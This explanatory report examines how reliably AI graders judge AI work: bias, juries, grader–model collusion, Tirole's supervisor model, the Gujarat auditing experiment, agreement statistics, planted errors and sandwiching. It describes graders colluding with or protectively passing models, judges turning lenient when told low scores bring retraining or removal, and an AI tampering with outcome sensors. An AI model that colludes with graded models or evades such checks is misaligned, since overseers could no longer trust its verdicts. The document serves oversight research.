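If a grader is biased about the source and adds half a point to everything the model writes, the model's win rate against the researcher will be too high. Training that compares the model's own drafts is unaffected, because the average rises by the same half point and no draft gains on the others. A bias about the conclusion does affect that training, because drafts can reach different conclusions.

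Self-preference can still influence training if some drafts resemble the grader's own writing more than others do. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking but haven't tested this.

### Hiding names, swapping order and mixing graders

Blind comparison should work well against bias from labels, since Zhu and colleagues' readers couldn't identify the AI texts without labels. It is less reliable with AI graders, which may recognise a style. *UDA* describes earlier research in which large models favoured their own answers when the names were hidden, but did so less when they saw the real names. Small models did the opposite. A developer could have another AI system rewrite both answers in a common style, but that system might introduce mistakes or remove a careful qualification.

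Showing answers in random order stops either side from benefiting on average, although a biased grader still gets individual pairs wrong. Organisers can also have every pair graded in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie, but with a grader like Claude Haiku 4.5 in *BayesJudge*, they would get many ties and learn little from them. A procedure that treats both sides equally can also make the grader less accurate. In *Judging the Judges*, swapping the order lowered accuracy on deliberately tricky questions by 11.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 6.5 for Llama.

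*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed replacing a single grader with a panel of different AI models. Pombal and colleagues tried this by taking the majority vote of five models from different developers. Accuracy stayed the same or improved, and self-preference fell but didn't disappear. One of the five votes still comes from a grader that may favour its own work, and that vote decides the result whenever the other four are split evenly. The graders' quality contributed more to the improvement than their variety did, so adding a weak model just because another company made it would help little.

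The panel's disagreements can also help reduce self-preference, which fell when Pombal and colleagues dropped the rubric items on which graders often disagreed. For research, though, this could remove the hardest and most important items.

### Questions without a prior opinion

Hidden names and mixed panels don't help if the graders all share a false belief. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, has proposed training models on questions where the graders have no prior opinion. If the hospital manager has no idea whether a blood test works, the model can't earn points by telling her what she already thinks, so it has to persuade her with evidence. The hope is that it will keep using evidence when the grader does have an opinion.

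Developers could choose such questions by asking graders for their probabilities beforehand and leaving out any question on which the graders are already confident. They would also have to withhold the model's answer at first. The participants in *Confirmation bias* began close to guessing, so most had little opinion to defend, but they still grew more confident in wrong answers after seeing those answers. A grader could do her own research first, or read the case for both answers before learning which one the model chose.

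The proposal doesn't remove a bias about form and may strengthen it, since a grader who knows nothing about a subject has less to judge besides the writing. A grader with no opinion about the answer can also still have a firm one about the method. The manager who believes that two published reports always describe two different groups of patients will apply that belief to every drug and test, including ones she has never heard of.

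## Whether the grader and the model can collude

A grader with no bias about the blood test can still give the model a pass it doesn't deserve. Suppose the model counts the two overlapping trials separately and an AI grader approves the answer. There are several possible reasons:

- *Explicit collusion*: the model and the grader have an agreement. The model might include a certain phrase to ask for a pass, and give the grader something in return.
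- *Tacit leniency*: the grader notices the overlap and ignores it without any agreement, perhaps because it knows that the developer will retrain a model that fails.
- *Correlated errors*: the grader doesn't notice the overlap, because both systems learned from similar texts to treat every published report as a separate trial.

The verdict is the same in each case, so to find the cause, the developer has to change the conditions and see whether the verdict changes.

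| Test | Explicit collusion | Tacit leniency | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the grader to count the trials itself, in a separate session | Counts correctly | Counts correctly | Makes the same mistake |
| Remove all mention of consequences | Probably still passes the answer | Fails it | Still passes it |
| Reword the answer and block other contact with the model | Fails it | Still passes it | Still passes it |

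In practice, a colluding grader that suspects a test could pretend to miss the overlap. One changed verdict could also be chance, so the developer would need many answers.

### When the grader gains what the model loses

Eva and Arthur have little reason to collude because their payoffs always add up to zero, so no division of the points leaves both better off than honest play. Suppose Eva earns half a point per round on average in honest play and Arthur loses half a point. If Eva deliberately guesses wrong, Arthur gains a point and Eva loses one. Arthur can't make up Eva's loss and still do better than in honest play, because every point it gives Eva is a point it loses.

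Taking turns winning doesn't help either, because each would average zero and Eva would give up the half point it earns by guessing honestly.

This protection fails if both care about something outside the game. Suppose the developer will release a product containing both systems only if Arthur passes, and each values the release at 3 points. In a round that Eva could win, the payoffs are now:

| Eva's guess | Eva | Arthur | Total |
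|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Deliberately wrong | −1 + 3 = 2 | +1 + 3 = 4 | 6 |

Eva does better by guessing wrong whenever the release is worth more than 2 points to it. Eva doesn't need a promise from Arthur, so the collusion can be tacit.

Developers can decide how a system earns points, but they can't be sure that a trained system values nothing else. Two copies of one model may share any other aims that training gave them. This is also a risk in a debate when Alice and Bob are copies. A zero-sum game gives some protection against collusion, but most AI graders aren't in one. GPT-6 Astra, for example, gained nothing by finding faults in the papers it graded for *Into the Unknown*.

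### Tirole's principal, supervisor and agent

Economists have studied the same problem in human organisations. Their usual starting point is a model that Jean Tirole set out in a 1985 working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), and published in 1986. An *agent* does the work, a *supervisor* observes the agent, and a *principal* relies on the supervisor's report. In one of Tirole's examples, the principal is a bank, the supervisor is an auditor and the agent is a firm being taken over. In another, the principal is the economics profession, the supervisor is a PhD adviser and the agent is the adviser's student. In third-party grading, the principal is the developer, the supervisor is the grader and the agent is the model.

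In one illustration, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner can see only that the parts have arrived, so a supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the worker and supervisor can't secretly pay each other, the owner can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, which gives the supervisor no reason to lie, and pay the worker less when the report shows many faulty parts.

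Secret payments ruin this arrangement. A bad report costs the worker money, so he can offer the supervisor part of that money to hide the faults, leaving both better off. In this extreme case, the supervisor always reports good work, and the owner gains nothing by hiring him. The supervisor becomes useful again if the owner can observe a result related to the parts' true quality and base the supervisor's pay on it.

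Tirole expects most hidden rewards to take forms other than money. He cites studies by the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in France's state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers, so managers struggled to learn what was happening in the workshops.

### What makes an honest report worthwhile

A simplified condition, which leaves out much of Tirole's model, shows what the principal has to offer. Reporting a fault pays if:

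*w + rP ≥ kb*

Here *w* is the supervisor's reward for reporting a fault, *r* is the chance of a re-check, and *P* is the supervisor's penalty for failing to report a fault. The agent gains *b* from a false pass, so it would pay at most *b* for one. Secret payments are costly to arrange, so only a share *k* of each payment reaches the supervisor.

Suppose *b* is 10, *k* is 0.6, *r* is 0.1 and *P* is 30. The bribe is worth up to 6 to the supervisor and the expected penalty is 3, so the reward must be at least 3:

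*w ≥ 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 3*

If the principal re-checks twice as often, the expected penalty rises to 6 and the supervisor needs no reward. If the re-checks find only half of the hidden faults, the expected penalty falls to 1.5 and the reward has to rise to 4.5.

A reward for reporting faults also gives the supervisor a reason to invent them. If a re-check exposes an invented fault and brings the same penalty, inventing one earns *w* − 3 on average. With the original numbers, *w* has to be exactly 3, because a smaller reward makes the bribe more attractive and a larger one makes it profitable to invent faults. Doubling the re-checks allows any reward from 0 to 6.

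The share *k* may also change with the size of the bribe. In a 1992 version of his model, Tirole took the losses on side payments as given. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) traces them to the supervisor's dislike of risk and concludes that they depend on how much is at stake.

A supervisor can also take a payment to stop looking for faults, as Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) point out in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. An AI grader that did this would approve the blood-test answer without opening the trial reports. It could truthfully say it had noticed no overlap, but its log would show that it hadn't opened the reports.

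### Where the comparison with AI graders breaks down

Tirole's main point also applies to AI. A developer uses a grader because the developer can't check everything itself, and the grader is of little use if it can hide faults without consequence to itself.

An AI grader, however, earns no wage, so *w* and *P* influence it only if the developer uses the results of re-checks to train it, or if the grader cares about *w* and *P* for some other reason. If the developer leaves the grader's parameters fixed, announcing a larger penalty can't make the grader more honest.

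The model has no money to offer the grader. It could promise to grade leniently when the roles are reversed, but a grader that starts each job with no memory of the last one can't check whether the model kept its promise. Tirole argues that long relationships help people enforce hidden deals, so erasing the grader's memory between jobs should make such deals harder.

But if both systems want the same outcome, they don't need a deal. Tirole's supervisor doesn't care how much the worker earns until the worker shares the money. A grader that values the model's release as much as the model does gets the whole benefit directly, so *k* is effectively 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the required reward rises from 3 to 7:

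*w ≥ 1 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 7*

Economic models also usually assume that the principal knows everything the supervisor and the agent could do, but a developer may not know all the ways one AI system can signal to another. On the other hand, a developer can make an AI grader judge the same work any number of times with no memory of having seen it before, which an employer can't do with a human supervisor.

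### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that better incentives make third parties more honest comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

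The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random |
| Source of the fee | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None announced | 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Late that year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

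Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. They reported 73% of plants as just below it, between 75% and 100% of the limit. The re-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Honest measurement errors would have scattered the readings in both directions, so the cluster just below the limit is strong evidence that auditors made up numbers.

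Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the usual system falsely showed that a plant met the limit. The new system lowered this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the drop can't be entirely due to better auditors.

The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Part of that figure comes from a few extreme readings at plants under the usual system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap those readings. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

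Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but they didn't assign that change at random. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe, and if auditors weren't assigned at random, they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

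A second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment to check the regulator's result. Developers often lack this advantage, because a second reading of a research answer is usually just another opinion.

### When the grader knows what a low score will do

AI graders can also change their verdicts when they know the consequences, even if nobody offers them anything. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three AI judges label 1,520 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. Each judge saw the same answers under four instructions. One was neutral, and the others added one of these warnings:

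- models with consistently low scores will undergo retraining
- models with consistently low scores will be permanently removed from service
- models with consistently high scores will go out to millions of users.

The effect was clearest on subtly harmful answers to questions from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests. The table shows the share of these answers that each judge labelled unsafe.

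| Judge | Neutral | Retraining | Removal | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The other results are less consistent. Across all types of answer to the HarmBench questions, the share labelled unsafe fell in 30 of 36 comparisons and rose in 3. On WildGuard, another set of safety questions, it fell in 16 and rose in 13. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points per judge across the two sets, but averaging the detailed figures in their appendix gives only 0.3 to 2.6 points.

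The judges sometimes became stricter on ordinary questions. DeepSeek-V3 labelled 55% of refusals to answer these questions as unsafe under the neutral instruction, and 66% when low scores meant removal.

Explicit collusion can't explain the leniency, because the answers were fixed in advance and offered the judges nothing. But the cause isn't certain. Gupta and colleagues were surprised that the prospect of release to millions of users didn't make the judges stricter. In all three cases, though, a high score benefits the model, so the results fit a judge that protects other models, but they also fit one that reacts to any instruction that sounds important. An instruction under which a *low* score would benefit the model could separate these explanations, because it would make a protective judge stricter.

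DeepSeek-R1 writes its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and a keyword search of that reasoning found no mention of the consequences. The search could have missed unusual wording, but a developer who relied on reading the reasoning would probably not have noticed the change.

All three judges were open models, and newer commercial ones may behave differently. Still, it takes no extra effort to leave the consequences out of the grader's instructions. This may not be enough if the grader can infer them, for instance because the work looks like a safety test.

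### Mistakes that different models share

Two AI systems can make the same mistake without any contact or shared aim. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of this overlap in mistakes, called CAPA, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

Simply counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree on most questions anyway. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong about 82% of the time. CAPA therefore adjusts for the agreement one would expect by chance:

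*CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and choose at random among the three wrong options otherwise. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will choose the same option about 65.3% of the time:

*0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.653*

If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their CAPA is about 0.42:

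*(0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42*

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than they would by chance, and higher scores mean their mistakes are more alike. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

In the main experiment, nine AI judges marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the team adjusted for how accurate those models were. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored lower than Llama on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% compared with 51%).

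Self-preference is therefore part of a wider pattern. A judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a right one will mark it correct whoever wrote it, so hiding the authors' names can't prevent the error.

The team also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend. Errors in the answer key could explain some of it, since two good models that gave the same correct answer would be marked as making the same mistake. The study used multiple-choice questions and models from 2024 or earlier. It doesn't show that similarity causes the judges' higher scores.

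Shared mistakes make a second grader less useful. Suppose each of two graders misses the overlapping trials in 20% of the answers that contain the error. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it in 4%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it in 12%:

*0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12*

### Who should choose and pay the grader

Using a grader from another developer makes it less likely that the grader and the model share aims or a private way of signalling. But a competitor may benefit from failing the model, and two companies that regularly grade each other's models could both start grading leniently. A grader from another developer may also still make the same mistakes as the model, so it would be better to measure how often each candidate grader does this and choose one that rarely does. Human experts may help too, since they learned the subject in other ways.

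An organiser should draw the grader at random after the model has finished its work, so that the developer cannot shop for a lenient grader and the model cannot tailor its answer to the one chosen. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' regrading, the choice of grader mattered, with Claude Opus 5.5 passing twice as many of the 30 submissions as GPT-6 Astra did. Even among equally good graders, a developer could pick whichever happened to give the highest score. Random assignment does little good if every grader in the pool makes the same mistake.

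Neither remedy helps much if the developer can reject the result or stop paying the grader. An outside body could appoint the grader and pay it from a common fund, as in Gujarat. Such reforms are rare even in established industries. In 2002, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to rotate their auditors, but Congress didn't adopt the requirement. Duflo and colleagues knew of no country that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

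The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to embedded third-party evaluators and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match this. Such evaluators could see logs and failed attempts that an outside grader never receives. But they would work alongside the same staff for months, and Tirole expects long relationships to make hidden deals easier. Rotating the evaluators regularly would help, and so would re-checks by people the company neither chose nor paid. If the evaluators use AI graders, they also need to know whether those graders make the same mistakes as the model. An independent evaluator whose grader shares the model's mistakes could still approve a count that includes the same patients twice.

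## How a grader's reliability is tested

Researchers usually test a grader by measuring how often its grades match experts' grades on a sample of the same work. A low rate can mean that the grader is guessing or misreading its instructions, but even frequent agreement doesn't prove that its grades are right.

### Agreement with experts

GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The 66% is a rate of agreement, not the automated grader's accuracy, as a simplified version of GDPval shows.

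Suppose there are no ties, one side's work is always better, and graders make their mistakes independently. Two experts who are each right with probability *p* agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*agreement = p² + (1 − p)²*

An agreement rate of 71% then means that each expert is right about 82% of the time:

*0.824² + 0.176² ≈ 0.71*

If the AI grader is right with probability *q*, its agreement with an expert is:

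*0.824 × q + 0.176 × (1 − q) = 0.66*

This gives a *q* of about 0.75. The AI grader's accuracy is higher than its agreement rate because some of the disagreements are the expert's mistakes. GDPval allows ties and gives half credit for near misses, so these figures illustrate the reasoning and don't estimate its graders' accuracy.

The first equation has a second solution, in which each expert is right only 18% of the time. Good experts and experts who are usually wrong in the same way can agree equally often, so choosing between the two solutions requires assuming that the experts do better than guessing.

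It also has to assume that mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that all the experts are wrong about the same 10% of comparisons, for instance because those answers contain an overlap that nobody in the field looks for. The same agreement rates of 71% and 66% then fit very different accuracies:

| Assumption | Each expert is right | The AI grader is right |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes are independent | 82% | 75% |
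| The experts and the AI are all wrong about the same 10% | 72% | 63% |
| The experts are all wrong about the same 10%, and the AI is right about it | 72% | 90% |

In the last row, the AI grader is much better than the experts, but the agreement test makes it look worse.

A grader that does well when tested on weak models' work may be less reliable on strong models' work, since Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest models.

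### Cohen's kappa

An agreement rate can also be high because one verdict is very common. Suppose an expert and an AI grader check 100 blood-test answers, and each passes 90 of them.

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| AI fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers. But two graders who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree on 82%:

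*0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82*

*Cohen's kappa*, which dates from 1960, corrects for this in the same way as CAPA, the measure of shared mistakes:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

*kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If the expert passed 90 answers, a grader that passed every answer would agree on those 90, but its kappa would be 0. The scientists' comments in *Into the Unknown* may have been mostly complaints, so a grader that failed everything could have agreed with most of them, but its kappa would also have been 0.

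In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models on second-language teaching, the best AI judge matched human verdicts 91.1% of the time and had a kappa of 0.746. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement.

Kappa also depends on the grading scale. In *RECITE* (2026), ten experts checked GPT-4o's grading of revised eligibility criteria. On a scale from 0 to 4, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.69, using a version that gives partial credit for near misses. The experts' kappas with each other ranged from 0.53 to 0.82. For yes-or-no verdicts, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.29, with a standard deviation almost as large. The two kappas aren't directly comparable, but a reader who saw only the first would think the grader much more reliable than a reader who saw only the second.

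Patwardhan and colleagues considered ordinary kappa a poor fit for GDPval because a tie lies between the other two verdicts. We can roughly correct for chance using the 56% agreement that graders would reach by picking among the three verdicts at random. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' 71% becomes about 0.34 and the automated grader's 66% about 0.23. The automated grader therefore achieved only about two-thirds as much agreement beyond chance as the experts did, although its raw agreement was just five percentage points lower.

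Kappa removes the agreement that comes from luck, but not the agreement that comes from shared mistakes.

### Planted errors

Organisers can test a grader without relying on expert verdicts by planting errors themselves. For example, they could take 100 sound blood-test answers, add a duplicate trial to 50 of them and leave the other 50 unchanged. If the grader flags 40 of the altered answers and 5 of the unaltered ones, it catches 80% of the planted errors and has a false alarm rate of 10%. Both numbers are necessary, because a grader that flagged every answer would catch all the planted errors but have a false alarm rate of 100%.

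With only 50 altered answers, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. Testing more altered answers would narrow this range, and making them takes little effort because a program can insert a duplicate trial thousands of times.

*Judging the Judges* cut some answers short, and every AI grader usually preferred the complete version. But a missing ending is easy to notice. Planted errors like this only test for faults that somebody thought of, and they may be cruder than the errors a model makes by itself.

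Organisers who use planted errors to estimate how many natural errors remain can get the wrong answer if graders catch the two kinds at different rates. Suppose a grader catches 80% of planted errors and finds 12 natural ones. If it also catches 80% of natural errors, there were 15 in total and it missed 3. If natural errors are subtler and it catches only 30% of them, there were 40 and it missed 28. The test can't show which is true, because it measures only the detection rate for planted errors.

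### Repeated runs

Grading the same answer several times shows how much a grader's verdict varies by chance. *SECQUE* (2025), a test of financial analysis, runs its AI judge five times on each answer. Each run gives 0, 1 or 2 points, and the total decides the final grade. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, runs its main judge three times on part of the work. Repetition can't reveal a mistake the judge makes every time, so *BenGER* also uses five other AI judges and several human graders on that part.

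Suppose one grader gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of runs, while another is always wrong about the same 20% of answers. If each grader were run twice, the first grader's two verdicts would differ on about 32% of the answers, and the second's would never differ. A majority vote over five runs would cut the first grader's error rate to about 6% but leave the second's at 20%, even though the second looks more reliable when each is run twice.

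### A second judge

A second AI judge can reveal mistakes that only the first one makes. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence that a grade is correct if they often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often AI judges on several panels made the same mistakes.

Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two styles of instruction each. The judges chose between pairs of answers for which the team already had trusted verdicts. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

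*effective number = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5*

Ten judges who each grade the same 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 verdicts, but these aren't 1,000 independent observations. Treating them as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. On one category of questions, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant result in 79% of samples when they treated the verdicts as independent, and in 52% when they counted each pair only once.

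Three better judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they still erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the trusted verdicts, because accurate judges would all disagree with a mistaken verdict and be marked wrong together.

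Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Adding five small open models to six leading commercial ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three strong judges.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models as judges by using each judge's answers to test questions as the answer key for other models. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer correct whenever they had made the same mistake. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked a right answer wrong whenever they had got the question wrong themselves.

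### Answers that become known later

A grader can be tested on questions whose answers become known only after the model and the researcher have done their work. For example, the grader says which blood-test prediction is better, and the organiser checks that judgement against a new trial when the results arrive. The trial can expose a mistake that the model, the grader and every expert share.

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) applies this idea to predicting share prices. Developers could train one model on the judgements of investment analysts who have AI help, and another on which shares rose over the following year. If the second model does much better, training on the analysts' judgements leaves some of the first model's ability unused.

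The test is slow, and an organiser needs about 150 questions with known outcomes to measure an accuracy of 75% to within 7 percentage points. In any single case, the worse prediction can do better by chance. The organiser also has to make sure that neither the model nor the grader has already read the result.

Cotra warns against relying on outcomes forever, because a sufficiently capable AI system might tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure what happened.

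### Correcting a measured win rate

An organiser who knows how often a grader is wrong can use a formula to correct the win rate. Suppose the model's work is better than the researcher's in 40 of 100 comparisons, and the grader is right 75% of the time whichever side is better. The grader correctly prefers the model in 30 of those 40 comparisons and wrongly prefers it in 15 of the other 60, so the measured win rate is 45% instead of 40%.

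Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that reverses this calculation:

*true win rate = (measured rate + r − 1) / (m + r − 1)*

Here *m* is the grader's accuracy when the model's work is better, and *r* is its accuracy when the researcher's is. For the example:

*(0.45 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40*

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many people have a disease when the test for it is sometimes wrong.

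A single accuracy figure isn't enough for the correction. The three graders below all average 75% accuracy over the two cases, and all report a win rate of 45%.

| Right when the model is better | Right when the researcher is better | True win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 65% | 20% |
| 75% | 75% | 40% |
| 65% | 85% | 60% |

The first grader favours the model and the last favours the researcher, so the same 45% could mean that the model usually loses or that it usually wins, depending on which grader the organiser used.

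The correction also adds uncertainty, because the organiser has to estimate both accuracies from a sample that experts have also graded. With 200 comparisons, the measured 45% has a 95% interval of about 38% to 52%. If the organiser estimates the two accuracies from 50 expert-graded comparisons each, the interval for the corrected 40% runs from below 20% to above 60%. More AI verdicts would narrow it only a little, since most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of expert verdicts.

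Weak graders make this much worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows with the inverse square of the formula's denominator. The denominator is 0.5 for a grader that is right 75% of the time and 0.2 for one that is right 60% of the time. The variance is therefore about six times as large for the weaker grader, even before counting differences in the other terms.

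Lee and colleagues treat the human verdicts as correct, so if the experts share a mistake, the formula gives the win rate those experts would have reported. The formula also assumes the grader's two accuracies are the same for the new model as for the work in the sample. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that these accuracies differ between models, and recommends measuring them separately for each pairing of model and grader.

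### Benchmarks for AI judges

A benchmark for AI graders is a fixed collection of work with trusted grades, on which anyone can test a new grader. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built one at OpenAI to test graders for *PaperBench*, which asks AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 AI conference papers from scratch. The rubrics, which the papers' authors helped write, contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements. An expert can take tens of hours to grade a single attempt.

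To test AI judges, the team graded every requirement by hand in partial replications of five papers and compared the judges' verdicts with these grades. Some replications were new, and the others were altered versions of the original authors' code. The table also gives the *F1 score*, which is high only if the judge passes most of the work that deserves to pass and little that doesn't.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 score | Cost per paper |
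|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48% | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 81% | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 83% | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.84 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the judge because it was almost as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. They call it a reasonable stand-in for a human judge but acknowledge that it is less accurate than an expert and that its verdict can change between runs. They leave it to others to test the judge on work designed to fool it.

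The 83% doesn't necessarily apply to the agents' real attempts. If o3-mini wrongly passed 17% of the unmet requirements, even an agent that had met none would score about 17%. But several agents scored below 10%, and one scored 2.6%. This is partly because an attempt without a script for rerunning the experiments automatically gets zero on many requirements. It is also easy to see that a nearly empty attempt fails. The judge's errors probably matter most on good attempts.

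A newer benchmark, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), covers long research reports and programming by AI agents. It leaves out ambiguous rubric items and those with little evidence to check, so that others can reproduce the trusted grades. This makes the benchmark more dependable, but a judge can do well on it without being tested on the items on which experts disagree.

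### Sandwiching

A benchmark needs somebody who can recognise the right answer, while developers most need graders for work that nobody can reliably check. Cotra's proposal is to practise on work that experts can check, but keep the experts away until the end:

1. Researchers choose a task on which the model could do better than ordinary people but not as well as experts. The model's ability is then "sandwiched" between the two groups.
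2. People without the expertise supervise or train the model. They may use AI assistants, divide the problem among themselves or ask the model for simpler explanations, but they may not use the experts' help.
3. Once they are satisfied, experts check how well they did.

In one of Cotra's examples, people who can't program supervise a model that writes short programs. In another, people fluent in only one language supervise a translator. For the blood test, hospital managers with AI assistants could grade 100 answers, and trial specialists would then count the overlaps the managers had missed.

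In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts at the end. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU collection. The other answered questions from the QuALITY collection about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with only five minutes per question. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it.

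| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

For the story questions, the last row gives the accuracy of people who had no time limit.

The participants did better than the model even though they knew less. On the exam questions, they asked about each possible answer separately and restarted the conversation in between to expose contradictions. On the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

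But the model's help also made people overconfident. When the combined vote on an exam question reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, it was right only 81% of the time, a gap that would be dangerous in a hospital.

The experiment had only five people per group. Bowman and colleagues also excluded the best participant from each group because those two outperformed the model on their own and didn't need its expertise. The rest saw the correct answer after every question, which people supervising a more capable system couldn't do. The study therefore didn't test whether non-experts can tell when their own method has become reliable, which is the hardest part of Cotra's proposal.

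Later researchers have used the design more loosely. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) counts as examples both weak-to-strong training, where a small AI model takes the place of the non-experts, and evaluations written by AI models instead of people. Khan and colleagues' debates have a similar structure, since the judges hadn't read the story and their answers were checked against a key to see whether the debate had helped.

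### Who checks the checker?

If experts check the AI grader, somebody may have to check the experts, and so on. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) explains why this is a serious problem for scalable oversight, the effort to supervise AI work that people can't reliably judge unaided. Because people struggle to evaluate such work, they also struggle to tell whether a method for supervising it has succeeded. An AI overseer could do the checking, but it may have hidden biases, or a more capable model may exploit it.

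Each level of checkers can review fewer cases more thoroughly than the level before, so the chain doesn't have to be endless. An AI grader might produce 40,000 verdicts, experts might review 500 of them, and a panel with the raw patient records might review 50 of those. The final check can use something other than an opinion, such as a planted error or the result of a new trial.

Adding levels of checking helps only with errors that the added levels can detect. If each of three levels catches 80% of the errors that reach it, and the levels fail independently, 0.8% of errors get past all three. But if there are 5% of errors that no level can detect, at least 5% get through, however many levels there are.

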